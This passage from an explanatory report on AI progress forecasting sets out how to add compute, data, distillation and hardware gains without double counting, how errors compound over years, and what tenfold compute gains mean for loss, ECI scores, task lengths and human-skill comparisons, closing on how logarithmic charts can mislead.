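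A residual that includes data is usable as long as nobody adds data again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, estimates a gain of 6x a year from everything except compute. A forecaster who reads that as the gain from algorithms alone might add data separately, at Patel and Han's rate of 1.51x a year. Over four years, counting data twice would inflate the total by a factor of 5.2.

It is equally wrong to use one study's data gain to fill a gap in another study that measured something else. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3,360x is lower than the earlier estimate of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, and they list data selection among the possible reasons. Patel and Han's 12x can't be used to fill that gap because it is based on benchmark scores, while both larger figures are based on prediction error. Text chosen to teach exam questions may do little to help a model predict ordinary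 web pages.

#### Distillation

When a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", published compute figures usually cover only the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full count. With the usual approximations it is

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the cost of running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training.

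Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. Suppose also that ordinary training would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to produce an equally good model of the student's size.

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 5x |
| Plus running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.2x |
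| Plus training the teacher | 1.46 × 10²² | 0.2x |

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. According to the formula, training a teacher for a single student always gives a worse model than using the same total compute for ordinary training. Distillation gives a better model only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and even then only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. It would therefore be just as misleading to count all of a widely used teacher's training compute toward one student. Dividing that compute among the teacher's uses is fairer.

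The 33x saving of DistilBERT leaves out the teacher too. Together, the two models took 103% of the compute that the teacher needed alone.

A forecast can count the teacher's compute twice. The teacher is often one of the largest models of its time, so the trend in training compute already includes it. If the software estimate comes from distilled students, the teacher's compute appears again as an efficiency gain. For this reason, Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data. According to Gradient Updates, distillation helps a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but doesn't let a developer whose largest run took 10²⁵ FLOP reach higher capabilities at that budget. Multiplying the frontier's compute by a gain from distillation therefore gives a total that doesn't match any model a developer could train.

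#### Chips, spending and engineering

Training compute is the product of the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated that these grew 1.41x, 1.69x and 1.53x a year, which multiply to 3.6x, but its direct estimate of growth in training compute was 4.2x. The two differed because Epoch AI knew the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others, so the three rates described different sets of models. In a check that few such totals in this field get, the product grew 4.3x a year among models with all three figures, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct estimate.

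Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending and some of it to better hardware, so compute growth already includes faster chips. A forecaster can multiply growth in spending by growth in computation per dollar, or use the growth in compute directly. A forecaster who takes compute growth of 5x a year and then adds the yearly 1.49x improvement in chip performance per dollar counts the chips twice, which makes the total too high by a factor of 4.9 after four years.

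Engineering gains are harder to assign. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them slow everything down, and the figure falls to 40%. Better programming brings it back to 60%. The engineers may well record a 1.5x efficiency gain, but an estimate of training compute that assumes the larger number of chips runs at 60% already includes that gain. In his other example, a new chip can work with less precise numbers, and staff adapt the training method to use them. If this makes training 1.3x cheaper, the gain could be counted under hardware or algorithms, but not both. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains part of Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year.

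*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, points out that the share of peak speed achieved in large training runs has varied by less than 2x in six years. It also warns against multiplying the speedups of individual operations. If attention takes 30% of the time in a training step, making it three times as fast saves 20% of the step's original time. Doing the same for a different operation that also takes 30% saves another 20%. The step then takes 60% of its original time, so training is 1.67x as fast, whereas multiplying the two speedups would give 9x.

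#### Gains that grow with compute

Forethought estimates how much software progress depended on growing compute, using projections based on the first version of the LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. In these projections, efficiency rose 21,400x (4.33 OOMs) between 2017 and 2025 along the historical path of rising compute, but would have risen only 155x (2.19 OOMs) at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. In OOMs, about half of the apparent software progress therefore required larger training runs.

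Multiplying the 21,400x by the growth in compute is valid for the past, because both happened. It becomes an error when a forecaster changes one trend and leaves the other alone. The two totals work out to 3.5x and 1.9x a year. A forecaster who assumes compute will stay fixed for four years but keeps the higher rate predicts a gain of about 150x, while the lower rate gives 12x.

A forecaster can also count a steeper scaling line twice. If an old method gains 10 points per OOM of compute and a new one gains 15, one more OOM of compute with the new method is worth 1.5 OOMs with the old one. Multiplying those 1.5 OOMs by the new method's 15 points predicts a gain of 22.5 points, which is too high because the 1.5 already includes the steeper slope. Effective compute is measured in OOMs of the baseline method, here the old one, so it should be multiplied by that method's 10 points per OOM, which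 gives the correct gain of 15 points.

### Savings in training and savings in use

A model has to be trained once, but it takes more compute every time someone uses it. A forward pass takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, so over a model's lifetime

total compute ≈ 6 × N × T + 2 × N × U

where T is the number of tokens in training and U is the number it processes in use. The two costs add, so savings on them don't multiply. Suppose training and use each take 10²⁵ FLOP. If both become ten times cheaper, the total falls from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴, which is a tenfold saving. Adding one OOM for each would give 100x. If only training becomes ten times cheaper, the total saving is 1.8x.

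Developers often train a small model on extra data so that it needs less compute in use, which Busbridge and colleagues call "overtraining". By Hoffmann's formula for prediction error, a model a quarter of the compute-optimal size can match the larger one if it trains on 11.5 times as much data. That takes 2.9 times the training compute but cuts the compute per token to a quarter, so the developer loses 0.46 OOM in training and gains 0.60 OOM in use. Adding these gives a net gain of 0.14 OOM, but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many tokens people will ask for, which isn't included in the sum.

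Estimates with similar rates can therefore measure different quantities. Byrnes lists three estimates, and says that those from Epoch AI and Amodei are about training models, while the one from price data is about using them. He thinks the price estimate mostly reflects the distillation of better and better large models into small ones. Its agreement with the other two is not evidence that any of them is right, and adding it to them would not give a faster rate for either training or use.

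### How errors grow over several years

Anson Ho's guess of 10x a year for software progress has an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, which is symmetrical in OOMs because 10 is the geometric mean of 2 and 50. If the logarithm of the factor follows a normal distribution, so that the factor itself is lognormal, the central value μ and the standard deviation σ are

μ = log₁₀ 10 = 1.00

σ = (log₁₀ 50 − log₁₀ 2) / (2 × 1.28) = 0.55

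The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution to the point that cuts off the top 10%. After T years the central value is T × μ. The width of the interval depends on how the errors in different years are related:

- if the same error persists every year, the 80% interval is T × μ ± 1.28 × T × σ
- if each year's error is independent, it is T × μ ± 1.28 × √T × σ

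Over four years both cases have a median of 4 OOMs, or 10,000x.

| Errors | 80% interval in OOMs | As a factor | Mean factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 1.2 to 6.8 | 16x to 6.3 million | 3 billion |
| Independent each year | 2.6 to 5.4 | 400x to 250,000x | 230,000x |

Independent errors partly cancel, because a good year can make up for a bad one. The wider interval is more appropriate here because Ho's range mainly reflects uncertainty about the true rate. If that rate is 3x a year, it won't average out to 10x in the long run. An analyst who simulates four years by drawing a new rate from the range each year will get the narrower interval without any new evidence about software to support it.

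The means in the table are far above the medians because large factors pull up an average much more than small ones pull it down. For a lognormal distribution,

mean factor = 10^(μ + 1.15σ²)

For one year, the mean gain is 22x, although the median is 10x. If the same error persists for four years, the mean is about 3 billion x, and the distribution gives only a 0.6% chance of exceeding it. That mean depends almost entirely on the shape of the extreme tail, which nobody has measured. Two forecasters with the same one-year distribution can also appear to disagree if one quotes the median of 10x and the other quotes the mean of 22x. Averaging in OOMs avoids this problem because the OOMs are normally distributed, so their mean and median are equal.

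Adding the ends of ranges also assumes that both estimates are off in the same direction. Adding the ends of Aschenbrenner's ranges, 2 to 3 OOMs of compute and 1 to 3 of algorithms, gives 3 to 6. If the errors were independent, the half-widths of 0.5 and 1 would combine as √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.1, and the range would be 3.4 to 5.6.

### Why the total can be firmer than its parts

Errors in estimates of compute and software progress are often linked and in opposite directions. When software progress is calculated by subtracting compute growth from total progress, overestimating compute growth leads to underestimating software progress. Suppose a year's improvement in models equals what 1.5 OOMs of extra compute would have produced. If compute is estimated to have grown by 0.7 OOM, the estimate for software is 0.8. If compute actually grew by 0.5 OOM, software contributed 1.0, and the total is still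 1.5.

A wrong estimate of how much compute helps is a separate problem. Ho and colleagues got a different slope k, the rise in capability score per unit of log compute, from each generation of Llama models. The table combines their results with training compute that grows 5x a year, or 1.61 in the formula's natural log units.

| Source of k | k | Yearly rise in score from software | Yearly rise from compute | Total rise | Total in OOMs a year |
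|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 2.0 |

The estimated contribution of software varies by half, but the total rise in score hardly changes. That rise also fits the trend Ho and colleagues measured directly among frontier models, which was 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The total in OOMs is much less stable, because converting points into compute means dividing by the uncertain k. For the same observed progress, the yearly gain in effective compute is about 20x with the Llama 2 slope and 100x with the Llama 3.1 slope.

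Whitfill proves a more general version in the appendix to his note on selection bias. In his simplified formula, the bias shifts credit between data and algorithms, but in a large sample the two mistakes cancel exactly when the two contributions are added to give the total yearly fall in the logarithm of prediction error. This assumes that the hidden differences between laboratories are unrelated to the date.

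A forecast that extends both trends unchanged can therefore use the combined rise in capability and ignore the split between compute and software. The split matters if compute is expected to grow faster or slower than before. For errors in the split to cancel, both parts must also come from the same analysis. Suppose a forecaster takes the software residual from a study based on compute growth of 5x a year and adds it to another study's figure of 3.5x for the same past growth. The total is then too low by 0.15 OOM a year, or a factor of 4.2 over four years, even though neither study contains an arithmetic error.

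### A procedure for adding estimates

1. For each estimate, write down the baseline, the measure of performance, the amount of compute and what the estimate includes. Leave out any estimate that doesn't match the others, or convert it first.
2. Look for a joint measurement of the whole change. If there is one, use it instead of the sum.
3. Choose one breakdown and give each gain a single place in it. Use either total compute or spending times computation per dollar, and decide whether software includes data. Count a teacher model's compute wherever its student counts as a gain.
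4. Keep savings in training separate from savings in use. To combine them, add up the FLOP for an assumed amount of use.
5. Take the growth in compute and the software residual from the same analysis, and check that together they reproduce the observed rise in capability.
6. Convert the factors to OOMs and add them. If the gains come from separate tests, also calculate a lower total that allows for interaction. Joint tests by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han came out 0.4 to 0.5 OOM below the sums, though both used small models.
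7. Convert the error ranges to OOMs as well. Multiply the width by the number of years if the error is likely to persist, or by its square root if each year's error is independent. Report the median with its interval, and label any mean as a mean.

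## What a threefold or tenfold gain buys in capability

A total in orders of magnitude (OOMs) measures a model's inputs. To estimate the model's capability, a forecaster also has to choose a way to measure it and learn how that measure changes with compute. The same tenfold gain might cut a model's prediction error by 3% and quadruple the length of the tasks it can finish.

### Prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that this error falls as a small power of training compute C:

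L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Three times the compute cuts it by 5%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord gets the same figure from OpenAI's chart, where the error falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.65, and the sixth lowers it by only 0.37.

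Hoffmann's Chinchilla formula adds a floor of 1.69 to the loss, because some of any text can't be predicted. When compute (C) is split optimally between model size and data, the formula implies that the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154). Ten times the compute cuts that part by 30%, and three times cuts it by 16%. This decline is steeper than in the 2020 law, but the part it applies to becomes a smaller share of the total loss as compute grows.

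| Starting compute | Predicted error | Cut from 3x | Cut from 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (2020 law) | – | 5% | 11% |
| 10²¹ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 2.33 | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 2.00 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 1.85 | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Halving the part of the error above the 1.69 floor takes about 91 times the compute. No amount of compute would halve a total error of 2.33, because half of that is 1.165, which is below the floor.

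These percentages look tiny partly because the error is an average of logarithms over single tokens. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the error by 0.046 per token, which adds up to 4.6 over a 100-token passage. The larger model therefore assigns the actual passage about 100 times the probability that the smaller one does. Researchers can't tell from this which problems the larger model will solve, so they use benchmarks to find out.

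### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gives their number as 41. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

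score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit estimates C for every model and D and α for every benchmark together, using only the scores, not release dates or compute. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

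The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

To get a slope for their model of AI-driven research, Cunningham and colleagues regressed ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute across many models. ECI rose by about 6.5 points for each e-fold (about 2.7x) increase in compute, which works out to about 15 points for 10x and about 7 points for 3x.

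A regression across models probably overstates the effect of compute, because the models with the most compute tend to be newer and to use better methods. The Llama slopes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoid this problem. The paper reports them on an older scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The two models are now 20 ECI points apart, so one unit on the old scale equals about 24 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index.

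| Source of the slope | ECI points from 3x | ECI points from 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Regression across models | 7 | 15 |
| Llama 2 family | 5 | 11 |
| Average of three Llama families | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 family | 3 | 7 |

The yearly trend also fits the lower slopes better. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At 15 points per OOM, that equals 8.6x yearly growth in effective compute. Training compute has grown about 5x a year, which would leave only 1.7x for software, well below most published estimates. At 9 points per OOM, effective compute would grow about 33x a year, leaving 6.6x for software.

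The relation between compute and score is noisy for individual models. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters used ten times the compute of the 7-billion version and scores 15 points higher. But the 34-billion version used 2.6 times the compute of the 13-billion one and scores a point lower. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion adds only 3.5. Returns may be falling there, but the 90% intervals of the two larger models overlap, so the smaller gain could be chance.

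#### What 15 points separates

In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with 166. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 159, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. At the recent pace, the 15 points between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K2.6 represent about 13 months of progress at the frontier, and the 7 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 represent about six months. Compute alone did not produce these gaps, since the newer models also had better methods and more post-training.

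The same gain in ECI points can raise scores much more on one test than on another. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two are equally difficult on its scale but have different values of α. The next table starts from a model with an ECI of 140 and uses the higher slope of 15 points per OOM.

| Benchmark | At 140 | After 3x (147) | After 10x (155) |
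|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 58% | 88% |
| WeirdML | 39% | 53% | 68% |

The formula gives about 95% on ARC-AGI at 160, so another tenfold increase could add at most about 5 percentage points. Someone who looked only at that test would conclude that more compute had stopped helping.

Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for benchmarks, and that a specialised model may get a low overall score even if it is very good in its field. Even the leading models are uneven across fields. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software-engineering version, a 6-point difference that is about as large as the gain from tripling compute.

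### Task length

METR's task lengths, which it calls time horizons, are easier to picture than an index. Ho and colleagues compared them with their capability scores and found a close relation, with an R² of 0.85:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

With the average Llama slope of 0.168 per factor of e, the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168). Ten times the compute then makes the horizon 4.2 times as long, and three times the compute doubles it. Across the three Llama slopes, the horizon grows by 2.8x to 5.5x for 10x the compute, and by 1.6x to 2.2x for 3x.

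By Epoch AI's simpler rule, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At 15 points per OOM, a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by three doublings, or 8x, and a threefold increase lengthens it 2.7x. The two methods agree fairly well on how ECI relates to task length, but they give different answers because they assume different ECI gains per OOM of compute.

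| Starting point: one-hour tasks | After 3x | After 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Average Llama slope | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Regression across models | 2.7 hours | 8 hours |

Both rows depend on the assumption that a one-point gain in ECI increases task length by the same proportion, whatever produced the gain. Ho and colleagues fitted their relation to models that differed in compute, methods and post-training all at once. If training for agentic work increases task length more than extra pre-training does, the table overstates the gain from compute alone. Converting ECI to task length also magnifies errors. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's ECI runs from 159 to 165, and a 6-point difference corresponds to more than a doubling of task length.

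### Model generations

People who have used several versions of ChatGPT often think of progress in generations. Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly 70 times the compute of the one before, or 1.85 OOMs more. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in compute is 54% of a generation and a threefold increase is 26%.

GPT-5 broke that pattern. Ho and colleagues suggest using the 24-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the current index as a yardstick instead. A tenfold increase in compute yields 0.4 to 0.6 of that improvement, and a threefold increase yields 0.2 to 0.3. They concede that this is hard to interpret. Even someone who knows both models well would struggle to guess which tasks a model two such jumps ahead could do.

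We can't use GPT-4.5 to check any of the slopes without knowing how much compute it took. It should otherwise be a good test of the effect of compute, since it had no reasoning training. It scores 11 points more than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it took about three times as much compute, which should have added 4 to 7 points, with the rest coming from two years of better methods. Vladimir Nesov estimates that it took nearly 30 times as much, which should have added 13 to 22 points, more than the whole gain.

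### Standard deviations of human skill

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to convert effective compute into human terms, assuming AI systems that could do all the research at an AI company. He estimated that each OOM of software progress would allow three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more skilled, measured by how much skill varies among people in one profession.

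| Software gain | Copies | Speed | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.7x | 1.1x | 0.6 SD |
| 10x | 3x | 1.25x | 1.2 SD |
| 100x | 9x | 1.6x | 2.4 SD |

Each row's three improvements come together. Greenblatt picked one possible balance between them, and a developer could choose another. He guesses that giving up the extra copies and speed would raise the skill gain only to 1.3 or 1.4 SD per OOM, because some discoveries make a model cheaper or faster but can't be turned into better thinking.

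#### The evidence for 1.2

The estimate draws on four comparisons, which disagree widely.

| Comparison | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.7 to 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

For the exams, Greenblatt converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on AP Calculus, and he estimates it at around 1 overall. He thinks GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5.

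OpenAI's reasoning models each did about one standard deviation better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the step from o1-preview to o1 was similar. But he is counting compute for reinforcement learning, which was then a small part of the total, so the result doesn't show what ten times as much total compute would do.

Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to better than the best. That is a gain of 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per order of magnitude. Greenblatt distrusts the figure because comparing two moments in a single run can make progress look too fast. The final version, which was larger, seems to have needed more compute to cover the same range. The program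 also searched through possible moves as it played, and he thinks the return would be closer to 1 SD per order of magnitude without that search.

The brain comparison starts from the correlation between brain volume and IQ. People whose brains are one SD (about 12%) larger than average have IQs about 0.3 SD higher. A tenfold increase in volume is 20 successive increases of 12%, so it would add 6 SDs of IQ. If training compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when developers increase data in proportion to model size, each OOM of compute would add 3 SDs. The correlation may also have other causes, such as ageing, which shrinks the brain and lowers test scores for separate reasons.

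The two comparisons that involve language models both give 1 SD or less. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 SD is slightly higher because of the other two comparisons, and because he was asking about a future in which AI has already automated AI research, which he takes as a sign that returns are high. He thinks the return is probably substantially lower for today's models, so 1.2 SD is a poor guide to what the next tenfold gain will bring.

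#### Ranks instead of standard deviations

Greenblatt also describes an alternative model, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank within a profession 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th best. He intends this only for AIs already in the top quarter or so. The next table compares the two models in a profession of two million people, assuming skill follows a normal distribution.

| Starting rank | After 3x, SD model | After 3x, rank model | After 10x, SD model | After 10x, rank model |
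|---|---|---|---|---|
| 317,000 (+1 SD) | 116,000 | 76,000 | 28,000 | 16,000 |
| 45,500 (+2 SD) | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| 2,700 (+3 SD) | 350 | 650 | 27 | 135 |

Further above the average, a gain of one SD cuts the number of people ahead of an AI by a larger factor, because a normal distribution thins out faster and faster. The SD model therefore predicts slower progress than the rank model among fairly good professionals and faster progress among the best.

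To extend ranks above the best human, Greenblatt suggests imagining many Earths and picking the best person from all of them, so that a tenfold improvement in rank means ten times as many Earths. He thinks this model predicts too little improvement at that level, and gives Go as an example. The best Go program one could train today with 10²⁵ FLOP might be 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the point where machines overtook people, and he expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. At 20x per OOM, the rank model gives 8,000 Earths for 3 OOMs and 26 billion for 8, so the example counts against the model only if the true distance is less than about 7 OOMs.

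He prefers SDs overall but thinks ranks may be more accurate around the level of top humans, where using SDs implies faster progress than he expects. He describes the figure as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". He measures some SDs across the general population and others within a profession, which adds to the error. An AI's strengths also differ from a person's, so it may far exceed any human at parts of a job while only matching experts at the whole job. Being several SDs better than the best person may not help much in a field where extra skill soon stops improving results.

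### Years of progress

Greenblatt suggests skipping the conversion and measuring gains in years of AI progress at the usual rate, which he puts at about 15x, or 1.2 OOMs, a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain is about ten months of progress and a threefold gain is about five.

The advantage is that one can extrapolate any measure that has risen smoothly. Suppose AI systems took two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. Five more years at the same pace would bring 2.5 more steps of that size. Greenblatt puts such a step at about 3 SDs, which makes 7.5 SDs in all. At 1.2 OOMs a year, that is 1.25 SDs per OOM, close to his other estimate. The agreement isn't evidence for either estimate, because the two years are an assumption.

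If AI is already speeding up research, calendar time has to be adjusted. If the step from median to best took one calendar year while research ran at three times its normal speed, it counts as three years of progress. Leaving out this adjustment would count the speed-up twice, once in the past rate and again in the forecast.

The usual rate has changed. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. On the older scale, Ho and colleagues put the pace at 0.35 units a year before the change and 0.69 after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. But growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, by 40% according to Epoch AI, so the change is probably real. "Five years of progress" could therefore mean 40 points or 80, depending on which years the forecaster has in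 mind.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

A developer can use more compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning, or inference, which means running the finished model for longer on each question. A tenfold increase improves capability by a different amount in each case.

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One showed accuracy rising with reinforcement learning compute and the other with inference compute. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but Ord worked out from the markings that each covered about two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement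 learning would take four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much compute.

A later chart for o3 supports this. Accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of reinforcement learning. The gains below are from the middle of the range, where the lines are fairly straight.

| More compute for | Gain on AIME from 3x | Gain on AIME from 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 14 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
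| Reinforcement learning | 7 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The pattern for inference is fairly common. Ord finds a similar rise from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, although some other models level off sooner on some tests. The evidence on reinforcement learning comes almost entirely from OpenAI's mathematics results. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other tests. This would fit his ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI has not published the figure.

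Adding pre-training to the comparison requires knowing how much of it inference can replace. Andy Jones measured this in 2021 with programs that play the board game Hex, and Epoch AI later studied the same trade-off. Ord takes both to show that using 1,000 times as much inference is worth about as much as using 100 times as much training. If so, matching a gain from pre-training takes 1.5 times as many OOMs of inference, and reinforcement learning takes twice as many OOMs as inference.

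| Pre-training | Equivalent inference | Equivalent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5x | 27x |
| 10x | 32x | 1,000x |
| 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

The middle column is the more reliable, though still imprecise. By Ord's ratio, Aschenbrenner's four OOMs of inference are worth 2.7 OOMs of pre-training instead of three. Cunningham and colleagues derive a range from Epoch AI's study by treating the useful work an AI does as its inference compute multiplied by a power of its capability. With their slope of 6.5 ECI points, a tenfold increase in training is worth 9 to 90 times as much inference, and a threefold increase 3 to 8.5 times as much. Ord's 32x is near the middle of the tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the range combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations.

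The last column multiplies two uncertain rates and assumes that both apply to the same task, although one was measured on board games and the other on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make use of longer answers, so the value of that training depends on how much inference the developer allows and can't be expressed as a fixed rate.

A tenfold increase in compute that adds little capability can still be worthwhile if the starting amount is small. Ord's example is o1 and o3. If reinforcement learning for o1 used 1% as much compute as pre-training, using ten times as much for o3 would raise the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, an increase of 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's charts suggest it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

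These rates describe what happens when a developer increases one kind of compute without changing its methods, so they don't set a limit on overall progress. When Ord published his estimates in October 2025, he expected compute scaling to deliver less from then on, but the best ECI score rose from 150 that month to 166 in September 2026.

A claim of a "10x" gain should therefore come with the kind of compute, the starting amount, what stayed the same and the measure of improvement. For a software gain, it should also include the baseline and whether the developer used the gain for skill, speed or more copies. For example, a complete and testable claim is that ten times the pre-training compute, starting from 10²³ FLOP and with the best split between model size and data, cuts prediction error by 4.7% under Hoffmann's formula.

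## What a logarithmic chart shows and hides

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The effect on the reader depends on which axis is logarithmic, as Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025).

### Two kinds of logarithmic axis

The familiar chart has time along the bottom and a logarithmic vertical axis. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. On an ordinary vertical axis 10 centimetres high, with GPT-4 at the top, GPT-3 would sit 1.5 millimetres above the bottom and GPT-2 0.02 millimetres above it. A logarithmic axis that starts at GPT-2 puts GPT-3 almost exactly halfway up. This makes all three points easy to read, but it also makes explosive growth look steady. Ord says charts like this understate progress, and gives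 Moore's law as an example.

Ord's "log-x chart" has an ordinary vertical axis for the result and a logarithmic horizontal axis for the compute or money spent. A straight line on it means that each equal improvement multiplies the compute or money required by the same factor, so the chart makes returns look better than they are. The technical name is "linear-log chart", which Ord thinks is useless because few people remember which axis comes first.

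OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on AIME uses a logarithmic scale only on its horizontal axis. The table shows where five points on the chart's line for inference compute would fall on a horizontal axis 10 centimetres long.

| Accuracy | Compute (first point = 1) | Position on a logarithmic axis | Position on an ordinary axis | Compute added since the last point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 cm | 0.1 cm | – |
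| 35% | 3.2 | 2.5 cm | 0.3 cm | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 cm | 1 cm | 6.8 |
| 65% | 32 | 7.5 cm | 3.2 cm | 22 |
| 80% | 100 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 68 |

The points rise at an even slope on the logarithmic axis, but on the ordinary axis the first four fall in the left-hand third and the curve flattens to the right. The last 15 percentage points take more than twice as much additional compute as the previous 45.

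A straight line on a log-x chart is also weak evidence of a clever method. Ord compares o1's line with results from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. This brute-force approach gave nearly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80%. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether it does. He would be more impressed by a steeper line, or by one that levels off at a higher score. Alpha-beta pruning, a classic technique for game-playing programs, halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to search ahead, which would double the slope.

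When both axes are logarithmic, even the apparent slope of a line can mislead. In an earlier essay for Forethought, Ord points out that the lines in OpenAI's 2020 charts of prediction error run from one corner to the other only because the axes are cropped to fit the data.

### How people read logarithmic charts

The economist Irving Fisher championed logarithmic charts in 1917, writing, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." In a post for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2020), researchers who had just run an experiment on charts of COVID-19 deaths quoted Fisher and replied that even specialised scientists don't get used to the scale.

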